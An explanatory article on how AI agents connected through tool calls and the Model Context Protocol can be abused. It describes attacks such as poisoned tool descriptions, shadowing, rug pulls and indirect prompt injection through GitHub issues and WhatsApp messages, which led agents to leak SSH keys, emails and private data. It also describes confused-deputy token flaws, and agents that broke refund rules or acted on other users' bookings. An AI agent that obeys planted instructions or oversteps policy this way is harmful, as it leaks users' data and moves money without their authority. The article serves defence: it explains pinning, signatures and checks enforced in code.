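# Business-logic abuse by AI agents through tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

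## What are tool calls, MCP and business-logic abuse?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments, such as looking up an order or refunding $40. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to find and call these functions. Companies now connect agents to live business systems this way, so a model's choice of function and arguments can move money.

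Business logic means the rules a business sets on who may do what, in which order, how often and up to what amount. Business-logic abuse means getting a result those rules exist to prevent by using functions that work as built. For example, a customer might talk a shop's agent into refunding the same order twice, or a stranger might get the refund by planting text where the agent will read it.

For example, a shop might run a customer-service agent with three tools, which read orders, issue refunds and send mail. The shop allows one refund per order, to the buyer, up to $100, within 30 days.

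### One tool call from start to finish

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, which runs the conversation and passes text to and from the model. A server is a program that offers tools; the shop might run one server for orders and refunds and rent another for mail. Clients are connectors inside the host, and each communicates with exactly one server. The host keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to inspect other servers.

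Suppose a customer writes that a $40 teapot arrived broken. To get the list of available tools, the host's clients send each server a tools/list request. Each server returns a definition of every tool it offers, with a name, a schema for the arguments (for the refund tool, an order number and an amount) and usually a tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. In the walk-through in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the host then merges the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. Although MCP keeps the servers separate, the mail company's description of its mail tool and the shop's description of its refund tool are therefore both in the model's context, the text from which it produces its next words.

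The model has no direct access to the shop's database, and acts by writing text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The host reads that text, finds the server that offers the tool, and has the right client send a tools/call request. The server runs the function and returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation. The model then makes another call or replies to the customer. For the broken teapot, a sensible run repeats this loop three times, to read the order, refund $40, and mail a confirmation. The model chooses each step based on everything in its context, including the last call's result.

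The Model Context Protocol specification calls this arrangement "model-controlled". Under its tools chapter, a human should always be able to deny a call, and servers must validate inputs, control access and limit how often a client can call. But according to the protocol's overview, the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so whoever writes the refund server decides whether it checks anything beyond the format of a request.

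A protected server also requires an access token, a credential that the client sends with its request to prove it has permission for certain actions, called scopes. In the authorization chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a separate authorization server issues the token and the MCP server accepts it. Suppose the shop's token permits refunds for any customer, because the agent has to serve all of them. The refund server can then confirm that the shop's agent is calling, but the token doesn't identify which customer is typing, and confused-deputy attacks exploit that gap.

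### Origin and scale

Before MCP, developers had to write a new connector for each data source they wanted a model to reach. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) presented a single protocol to replace those connectors. Anthropic also supplied ready-made servers for common systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. It credits two of its employees, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, with creating the protocol.

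On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers in its launch announcement. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers.

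The number has since grown several times over. In the release post for the specification of 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their four main kits, and more than a billion total downloads each for the Python and TypeScript kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a lower figure, over 400 million a month, which it describes as a fourfold increase within the year. Download counts overstate the use of any popular library because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. They are better evidence of how widely MCP has spread among developers than of how many agents are running.

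Most of the weaknesses do not depend on MCP. Model providers also offer plain function calling, in which the developer gives the model the function descriptions directly, without a separate server. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method for its retail and airline agents five months before Anthropic released MCP. Those agents followed the same loop of choosing a function, filling in arguments and reading the result, and they already had trouble following a written company policy. The main difference with MCP is that the person who writes a tool's description may have no connection with the business that runs the agent, and the server's list of tools can change after the business has approved it.

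### Instructions and data in one stream

When the model issues the teapot refund, its context contains text by several authors. The shop wrote the refund rule, the servers' developers wrote the tool descriptions, and the customer wrote the complaint and perhaps also a delivery note inside the order record that the first call fetched. A human clerk could easily tell these apart, but a language model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

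Chat formats label which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give instructions priority over text in the data that merely looks like an instruction. But the labels reach the model through the same channel as everything else, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. In one attempt at a firmer boundary, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data that wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed block, so that an instruction runs only when an explicit call refers to it.

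How far could such methods go? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove a limit. They start from the fact that a model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by means of one shared table. The same token gets the same vector whether the shop typed it or a stranger did. Now imagine the best possible detector, which inspects a vector inside the model and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, where both are equally common. Its error rate is

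error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of vector lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9 the detector is still wrong one time in twenty, and only complete separation brings the error down to zero.

The overlap is certain for vectors entering the model, because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, the overlap in deeper layers, where the surrounding text has altered each vector, and much of the argument depends on that assumption. The formula also gives no value of TV for any real model, so even if the whole argument is accepted, it rules out a guarantee but does not predict how often attacks will work. It also leaves room for checks outside the model, such as a limit in the refund server's own code, which applies regardless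 of who wrote which sentence.

The shared stream makes indirect prompt injection possible. An attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The attacker doesn't need access to the application and can plant the instructions in a web page or email that the model retrieves. The same experiments showed that planted text could control whether and how a model called other programs. This finding matters most for a shop, because an agent with a refund tool can pay out money, while the damage from a chatbot that can only talk is mostly limited to what it can say. David C estimates the damage by asking what the worst case would be if the attacker had direct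 access to the tools.

### Abuse without a coding fault

Web developers met a similar confusion of data and instructions decades ago in SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text in a web form and the database runs it as part of a command. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public dictionary of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this flaw as *CWE-89*. The known cure is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command and the value separately so that the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. A reviewer can spot code that lacks this separation without knowing what the business sells or what its refund policy is.

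Prompt injection has no such cure yet, and David C thinks there may never be one, because a model has no separate slot for values. Even if someone found a cure, the shop would still face customers who ask for more than the rule allows.

That problem falls under a different entry in MITRE's enumeration, number 840, *Business Logic Errors*. It covers flaws that let an attacker manipulate an application's business logic, typically through legitimate use of its functions. Automated tools have difficulty finding these flaws because nothing crashes. A request for a $250 refund is well-formed, and whether it is wrong depends on a rule that may not be in the code.

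MITRE treats CWE-840 as a grouping and forbids analysts to file vulnerabilities under it. They have to identify the underlying mistake instead, and several entries in the group fit the shop closely. *CWE-837* covers products that fail to limit a user to performing an action once, and its examples include requesting a refund. Two other entries cover unverified ownership and unenforced workflow steps. MITRE also records a debate about whether business-logic flaws are a new kind of problem or variations on familiar ones. The second view seems more useful for agents because it directs attention to the refund function that accepted the request as well as to the model that made it.

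Abuse does not require an injection, and a rule can fail with no attacker present. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing agents against business rules, defines a business logic bug as a case where a rule applies and the agent's behaviour violates it. The definition does not mention intent, so an honest customer who misremembers an order number can trigger one.

### Who checks the refund rule

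On a conventional website, programmers would write the shop's rule as checks in the refund function, which would reject any request that failed one. The shop could let its agent call the same function. It could also paste the rule into the agent's instructions, provide a refund tool that accepts any order number and amount, and rely on the model to apply the rule.

| Part of the rule | Conventional website | Agent with the rule only in its instructions |
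|---|---|---|
| One refund per order | Code looks up earlier refunds and rejects a second | The model has to look for an earlier refund and take notice of it |
| To its buyer | Code compares the logged-in account with the one on the order | The model judges from the chat who is asking |
| Up to $100 | Code compares the amount with the limit | The model fills in the amount |
| Within 30 days | Code compares two dates | The model reads a date and works out the interval |

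The amount looks like the easiest of these for a model to check. The count is harder because the first refund may have happened last week, in another conversation that the model has no record of. MCP has had no sessions since the July 2026 specification, so a server can't relate one call to the next unless it stores something itself or the model passes an identifier along. The Model Context Protocol specification says that such an identifier confers no authority and advises servers to check the caller's permission every time, which they should also do for order numbers.

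Sometimes no written rule stops an agent from acting on another user's property. In the opening example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent does so, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The agent's instructions required it to identify the user, and the tool required a reservation number, but no written rule required the reservation to belong to that user. Quan and colleagues tested agents built on two different models. Most of the distinct rules that the agents broke by acting on another user's property were missing from both the instructions and the tool definitions (8 of 9 with one model, 9 of 10 with the other). This problem rarely arises on a website, because "my orders" shows only the orders of the person who has logged in.

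A smaller difficulty is that the 30 days could run from purchase or from delivery. A programmer has to pick one before the code will run. Someone writing a prompt may not notice the ambiguity, and the model may then count from purchase for one customer and from delivery for the next.

Real designs enforce some rules in code and leave others to the written policy. In the test environment of Yao and colleagues, the code returns an error if the agent uses a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But the airline's baggage allowance exists only in the written policy, and the agent enters the number of bags to charge for. Yao and colleagues compare this to the freedom that real-world agents have. That probably explains much of why such rules are missing from the code, since many internal functions predate the language model and were meant for employees who had training and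 could be fired.

Even a clear written rule is also weaker than a check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated customer who presses a retail agent to send a refund to a different payment method from the one used for the order. The instructions forbade this, but even models as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the best available, broke the rule. When the condition became a check that had to pass before the return tool could run, the agent refused and handed the case to a human. This is one scenario and the model is now a year old, but the check would have worked the same way with any model.

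Writing a policy out in full at least shows how much of it code could take over. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties for an online retailer's refund agent. Two of these are to confirm eligibility before moving any money and to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. A program can verify both from the record of calls. Quan and colleagues propose roughly the same division, in which the tools would enforce ownership, argument values and the order of calls, and the model would handle conversational rules such as getting a customer's confirmation. By that standard, every part of the shop's refund rule belongs in code. The model would still have to decide whether to believe the customer about the teapot, and whether someone who writes on day 31 should speak to a person.

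## How can a tool's own description mislead an agent?

Many of an agent's actions are not checked by code, and some of the text that guides the agent comes from outside the business. In the shop, the mail company writes its own tool's description. If the mail company, or someone who has broken into its systems, adds an instruction to that description, the model may follow it.

An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, named this attack tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes the attack as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The term also covers instructions planted in a tool's schema or output.

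### What the model reads and what the user sees

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent, by connecting it to a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and send their contents along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read Cursor's MCP settings file, which typically holds credentials for other servers, and the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. It sent the contents of both to the malicious server.

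Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid much of the input, including the SSH key, even in its extended view. Many MCP clients also didn't show the full tool description, so users approved calls without seeing all the text that the server's developer had given the model.

A tool's description is supposed to influence the model. An honest description of the shop's refund tool might include an instruction to look up the order first, and nothing in the format distinguishes that instruction from a malicious one. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless the server is trusted. But if a host also withheld the description, the model would have little basis for choosing a tool.

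The weakness isn't limited to Cursor, the one program in this early 2025 example. The Hacker News (2026) cites a later benchmark, MCPTox, in which attacks using poisoned descriptions succeeded up to 72.8% of the time.

### Harm from a tool that nobody calls

The model has every tool's description in its context before it chooses a tool, so a poisoned description can change how the agent uses a different tool, even one from another company's server. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. In a second experiment with Cursor, they connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious adding tool, whose description now contained a false rule about email. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and revealed the substitution only in the call's arguments.

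A poisoned description can also have a delayed effect. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that does nothing noticeable until the user types an everyday phrase. The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation up to that point.

A week after the first disclosure, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a change of description. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and to the attacker's server, which had a single tool that supplied a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages, and the user was not notified. When the user next sent a message, the agent redirected it to the attacker's number and attached the chat history in its context.

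The attack did not require the agent to call the fact tool. The trusted WhatsApp server sent the stolen messages at the agent's request. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the user's files, would not have stopped the attack, because it relied only on the server's text.

Cursor again asked for confirmation, this time before sending the WhatsApp message. The dialog showed only the start of the message and gave the recipient as a raw phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. The user would have had to scroll right to see the chat history.

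Two days later Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read them in the result of the tool that lists recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder than the one through a tool description, and the researchers had to rewrite their message before it worked. One reason, they suggest, may be that training teaches models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. But the attacker didn't need to persuade anyone to install anything. A public post on the code-hosting site GitHub later hijacked an agent in much the same way.

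These experiments contain four forms of tool poisoning:

| Form | Who controls the harmful text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The server's developer, or anyone who can alter the server | When the host lists the tools |
| Poisoned result | Anyone who can write in the data that the tool returns | After the agent calls the tool |
| Shadowing | The developer of one server, to affect the use of another server's tool | When the host lists the tools |
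| Rug pull | The developer, or an intruder, after the user has approved the tool | When the host next lists the tools |

The forms overlap, and the first WhatsApp attack was both a rug pull and a case of shadowing. In the shop, the mail company could affect how the agent handles refunds by poisoning its own tool's description, before or after approval. A customer can't change any description, but one who can write a delivery note can poison the result of the order lookup.

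### A malicious server in real use

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. Postmark, an email delivery service, maintains an MCP server that lets agents send email, and publishes the code on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had never put its server on npm and had no involvement with the copy.

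The first 15 versions of the copy worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. These emails could contain anything from an invoice to a password reset. The agent had no sign of a problem because each email reached its intended recipient and the tool reported success.

Koi's automated system, which looks for suspicious changes in behaviour between versions of a package, flagged version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then located the line. The developer didn't reply to their questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, recorded the case on 26 September and lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

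The number of emails the developer collected is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organisations, with 10 to 50 emails stolen from each per day. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and it sells a product to block such packages.

The dates reported by The Hacker News (2025) make the higher figures hard to believe. The developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so teams can't have trusted the tool for months, as Koi described. Some of the package's 1,643 total downloads were probably of the earlier, harmless versions, and one organisation can account for many downloads.

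This case did not involve a poisoned description. According to Koi, the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16. The agent sent the email that the user wanted and the server's code made the copy, so a model that could recognise and ignore every malicious instruction would still have leaked the same emails.

Attackers have also used poisoned descriptions. In early 2026 the security company Socket found malware in npm packages and named it SANDWORM_MODE. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* dates the disclosure to 20 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports at least 19 packages. SecurityWeek reported that, once on a developer's computer, the malware added a rogue MCP server to the settings of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The server's three tools had names suited to ordinary programming work. According to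 SC Media, their descriptions contained instructions meant to make the assistant quietly hand over the user's credentials. The npm registry no longer carries the packages.

Poisoned descriptions moved from demonstrations to working malware within a year. However, the attacker in this campaign was already running code on the victim's computer and had other ways to steal credentials, so the case is weak evidence of how much damage a poisoned description does when it is the attacker's only way in.

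### Microsoft's invoice agent

In June 2026 Microsoft Incident Response, a team that helps organisations hit by cyberattacks, described how tool poisoning could work in a finance department. In its example, the department builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use a database of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside "enrichment" service that checks bank details. A manager approves the outside service without a separate security review.

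Later, someone updates the service's tool. Its name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now contains an added instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the next request. If the setup doesn't require new approval for such changes, the new text takes effect at once. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary to the service, which returns a believable answer and passes the data to the attacker.

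The invoice case is an illustration. Microsoft calls it an attack pattern and gives no victim, date or loss, and The Hacker News also reads it as an example built to show the method. Microsoft says it has observed the techniques in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents", but it isn't disclosing details of any affected organisation. There may well be real intrusions behind the account, but without a count or a described case, outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether any got as far as the theft in the example.

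The example does show how tool poisoning becomes business-logic abuse. The analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the agent is allowed to send data to the checking service, so each call looks acceptable on its own. The department would presumably object to sending that service thirty unrelated invoices to answer a question about one supplier, but none of its systems checks for this.

### Pinning an approved definition

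The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a server that supports change notices send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but a malicious server can ignore this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, also see the protocol's weaknesses particularly on the client side.

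A client can make the check itself by pinning. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of the tool's definition and stores it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. Each time the server lists its tools, the client tests whether

hash(current definition) = hash(approved definition)

and blocks the tool or asks for new approval if the two differ. The hash should cover the whole definition, because the model also reads the names and explanations of the arguments.

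Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its original disclosure. Ten days later, its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for tool poisoning and rug pulls, and *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, lists pinning among the scanner's functions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies hashing each tool's description and schema and raising an alert when the schema changes. Comparing hashes takes almost no computing power and no second model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) presents a prototype that combines this check with a scan of the text, and the prototype rejected a rug pull staged with MCP's own development kit.

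The timing of the client's comparison also matters. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a system that checks about ten servers once a day, at 4 a.m. It caught a simulated rug pull, but if a description changed at 5 a.m., an agent could use the new text for 23 hours before the next scan. A client avoids this gap if it compares hashes every time it fetches the list, before the model sees anything.

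A proposal called SEP-1766 would add part of this to MCP by requiring every server to publish a hash for each tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) listed it as still open on 1 May 2026, and the tool definition in the July specification has no field for a hash or a signature. Published hashes would make changes easier to track, but a malicious server could publish a correct hash of its new, poisoned text, so protection depends on the client's own record of the old text.

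Pinning a tool's definition guarantees that the model reads the version the user approved, but the code behind it can still change. In the postmark-mcp case, the tool's description would still have matched the pinned copy. Users who had instead pinned the package at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line.

Pinning a package works less well when the package downloads its main code each time it runs, a case that *MCP-38* describes. If the server runs on the provider's computers, the client has no package to pin, and the provider can replace the code at any time. Even honest developers let a tool's description and code become inconsistent. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines servers with this problem and recommends that clients check for consistency before showing a tool to the model.

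### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a text has changed, but not who wrote it. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose an extension to MCP that would use digital signatures to establish who wrote a tool definition. The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. Each definition also has a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user has to approve. The client also stores a hash, so it would notice if a provider changed the text but kept the old version number.

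Signatures are most useful against impersonation. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a malicious server that offers a copy of a trusted document scanner, with the same name and description. They call this tool poisoning, though Invariant Labs uses that term differently. The impostor can't sign the copy as the real provider without stealing the provider's private key.

Requiring a signature would have stopped postmark-mcp only if the signature had to come from Postmark's own key. A client that accepted the package developer's key would also have accepted version 1.0.16, because the same person published it.

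ETDI partly covers the code. A signed definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests its underlying service accepts, so that a change to the contract triggers a new approval. But this wouldn't necessarily catch the rug pull that Bhatt and colleagues use as their example, in which a wallpaper tool keeps its version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files to upload. The tool could do this while accepting the same requests as before, which would leave the contract and its hash unchanged.

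The proposal includes no measurements of how well it works, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that it needs careful key management and wide adoption by tool providers and client developers. Sharif makes a similar proposal in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft provides for signatures over the whole tool definition and lets clients and servers that don't support them keep working as before. That would make adoption easier, but the signatures don't protect clients that never check them.

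More basically, a signature doesn't show that a tool is safe. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a validly signed tool that extracts text from documents. An agent called it six times on personnel, board, finance and public documents. Hidden code in the tool kept material from earlier calls and added it to the next request to an outside text-recognition service, which the tool had permission to contact.

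They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and internet addresses a tool can reach. In its stronger configurations, the defence blocked every attempt to send data directly to an address that wasn't allowed. But the hidden transfer succeeded in all three trials of each of the seven configurations, because its destination was an allowed address. Aun and colleagues got better results by limiting the data the tool received. They ran each call in fresh copies of the tool, gave each copy only the data its destinations were allowed to see, and detected no leak in 153 attack runs.

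### Reviewing changes, and the first approval

When a hash no longer matches, someone has to decide whether the new text is acceptable. Microsoft advises businesses to review changes to a production tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer writes. That makes sense because the model reads both. The reviewer needs to see the complete old and new definitions, not the shortened version that Cursor displayed.

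Such a review would probably catch an instruction as out of place as the one in the invoice example. A subtler change is easier to miss, especially for a reviewer who has just approved twenty harmless updates. The reviewer never sees a change that affects only the code.

All three defences depend on the description being safe when it is first approved. If it was already malicious, its hash will still match, the developer's signature will still be valid, and there will be no change to review. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their own scan would record an already poisoned server as good. This could happen with malware such as SANDWORM_MODE, which put its server into the assistants' settings without asking anyone. A client that pinned whatever it found there would have stored the poisoned descriptions as its baseline.

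Someone therefore has to read the whole definition before the agent first uses the tool. Software scanners can help, though they miss some attacks. Because the host decides what text the model receives, the shop could also replace the mail company's description of its tool with one the shop wrote. The agent would then never read the company's wording when it lists the tools, although it would still read whatever the mail server returns after each call.

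## How does an agent become a confused deputy?

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The shop's agent is at risk even after the shop has reviewed every tool description, because it reads customers' messages and delivery notes while holding a token that can refund anyone's order.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's system directory held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also updated a file in that directory with statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in the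 directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. Hardy points out that a ban on writing to other directories would have broken a useful feature. The programmers couldn't have excluded the system directory by name, because it didn't have that name yet when they wrote the code, and some users might have had good reason to write there. Excluding only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

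Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler needed the staff's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it could not indicate to the operating system which permission it was using. The user's request supplied only a file name, so the operating system checked for permission elsewhere.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. With the user's authority selected, an attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some programs turned out to need more than two, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Under this design the user hands the compiler a capability for an output file, and a user who has no capability for the billing file can't direct the compiler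 to it. The compiler's own capability covers the statistics file and nothing else. (By 1988 Hardy worked for Key Logic, which made an operating system built on capabilities, so the paper is also an argument for its author's product.)

The shop's refund tool works like the compiler did before any of these changes. It receives the order number as ordinary text, and its permission to refund the order comes from the shop's token. A customer who types a stranger's order number does roughly what the Tymshare user did.

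An agent can become a confused deputy because of the authorization system that issues tokens or the model that decides how to use them. The two problems need different fixes, and fixing the authorization system does not change how the model decides to use tokens.

### One consent, two clients

MCP bases its authorization on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The program sends the person's browser to an authorization server, which shows a consent screen. If the person agrees, the authorization server sends a temporary code to the program's registered address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token.

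Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can go wrong with a proxy, an MCP server that connects agents to another company's service. Suppose the shop's staff use a proxy to connect their AI applications to an online accounting service. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the accounting service, but many different clients may connect through it, and a feature called dynamic client registration lets any new client register itself.

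An employee connects a legitimate client to the proxy and approves the accounting service's consent screen. The service's authorization server sets a cookie in the employee's browser that records the approval. Later, an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gets the employee to open a link. The accounting service recognises the proxy's identity, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The authorization code goes to the attacker's client, and the attacker can act in the accounting service as the employee.

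The accounting service's behavior is reasonable because the employee did approve the proxy. But the employee meant to approve only one client, and the approval covered the identity that the proxy uses for all its clients.

The proxy can prevent this by asking the user for consent itself, separately for each client. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires it to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before sending a user to the outside service. The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy remembers consent in a cookie, the cookie must be tied to that client. The proxy must also reject any request whose return address doesn't exactly match the one the client registered.

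With these checks, the attacker's link would open a consent page for an unfamiliar client. The employee would then decide whether to approve the client, though they could still do so without reading the page, particularly if the attacker had chosen a plausible name.

### Tokens for a single service

A different mistake, token passthrough, occurs when an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it is meant for that server, then forwards it to another service. For example, if the shop's refund server needs to contact a payment company, the simplest code would forward whatever token the agent sent.

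MCP's authorization rules forbid the refund server from passing a client's token on to the payment company. The payment company might assume that the refund server had checked the token, when neither had. Its logs might also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which would make a fraudulent refund harder to investigate. If the same token works at both services, a client could go directly to the payment company and avoid any limits the refund server applies, such as an hourly cap on requests. According to the MCP guidance, an attacker who breaks into one service could also use the tokens found there to enter the others.

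The solution is to bind each token to an audience, the one service that should accept it. The refund server checks that

audience(token) = this refund server

and rejects the token otherwise. To contact the payment company, the refund server uses a separate token with the payment company as its audience.

This prevents the refund server from accepting a token meant for, say, the mail server. But it also gives the refund server its own authority at the payment company. If its second token covers all customers' payments, the refund server has to check whether each request justifies using that token. A server that doesn't check becomes a confused deputy itself.

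In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an identifier that links one call to the next, such as a shopping cart's number, gives its holder no authority. The protocol's guidance advises a server to store the cart under both its number and the user's identity, taken from the verified token, so that nobody else can use the number. Hardy's design did the opposite and treated holding a reference as permission. A capability system keeps its references where programs can't forge them, but an MCP cart number passes through the model's context as plain text and might leak from there into an email or a log.

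### The rules from 2024 to 2026

The first revision of the MCP specification, dated 5 November 2024, left authorization to developers.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No standard authorization rules |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional rules based on OAuth 2.1, under which an MCP server could issue its own tokens |
| 18 June 2025 | MCP servers accept tokens and authorization servers issue them. Clients must name the server for which they want a token. New guidance covers confused deputies and token passthrough |
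| 25 November 2025 | A client can identify itself with a web address that its developer controls. Clients can ask for extra permissions when a task needs them |
| 28 July 2026 | Deprecates dynamic client registration and removes sessions from the protocol |

The June 2025 revision did the most to prevent the confusions described above, because it requires a client to name the server it intends to use the token with. The authorization server can then write that audience into the token, so a malicious server that receives the token can't use it elsewhere.

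The last two revisions changed how clients identify themselves. With dynamic registration, a client could sign up under almost any name. With the newer method, the authorization server fetches the client's details from a web address, so an impostor would need to control the real developer's site to pose as that client. But this means the server fetches addresses supplied by unknown clients, and the Model Context Protocol guidance warns that an attacker could supply the address of a private internal system. Dynamic registration is deprecated but can still be used, and proxies that support it remain open to the consent attack if they lack the other protections.

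Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to individual servers and their developers. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, notes that all four main development kits supported the revision by the end of its first day. A server that relied on sessions to keep users apart now has to separate them in its own code. But Kale's argument may overstate the change, because MCP has always depended on developers to implement its security rules. A careless developer could forward tokens under the June 2025 revision and still can.

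### A public post and a private repository

Even if the developers follow all of these rules, and the agent has a valid token for the right service and the user's consent, it can still read a stranger's text and act on it.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository containing a simple game and several private repositories. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. The agent, like the user, had access to all of the account's repositories.

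On GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a public project by posting an issue. The researchers posted one that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the project's open issues, it read the post, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public project. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

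Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers used a demonstration account, and a single success doesn't show how often the attack would work. However, Claude 4 Opus was one of the best models available at the time, and the planted instructions were fairly simple.

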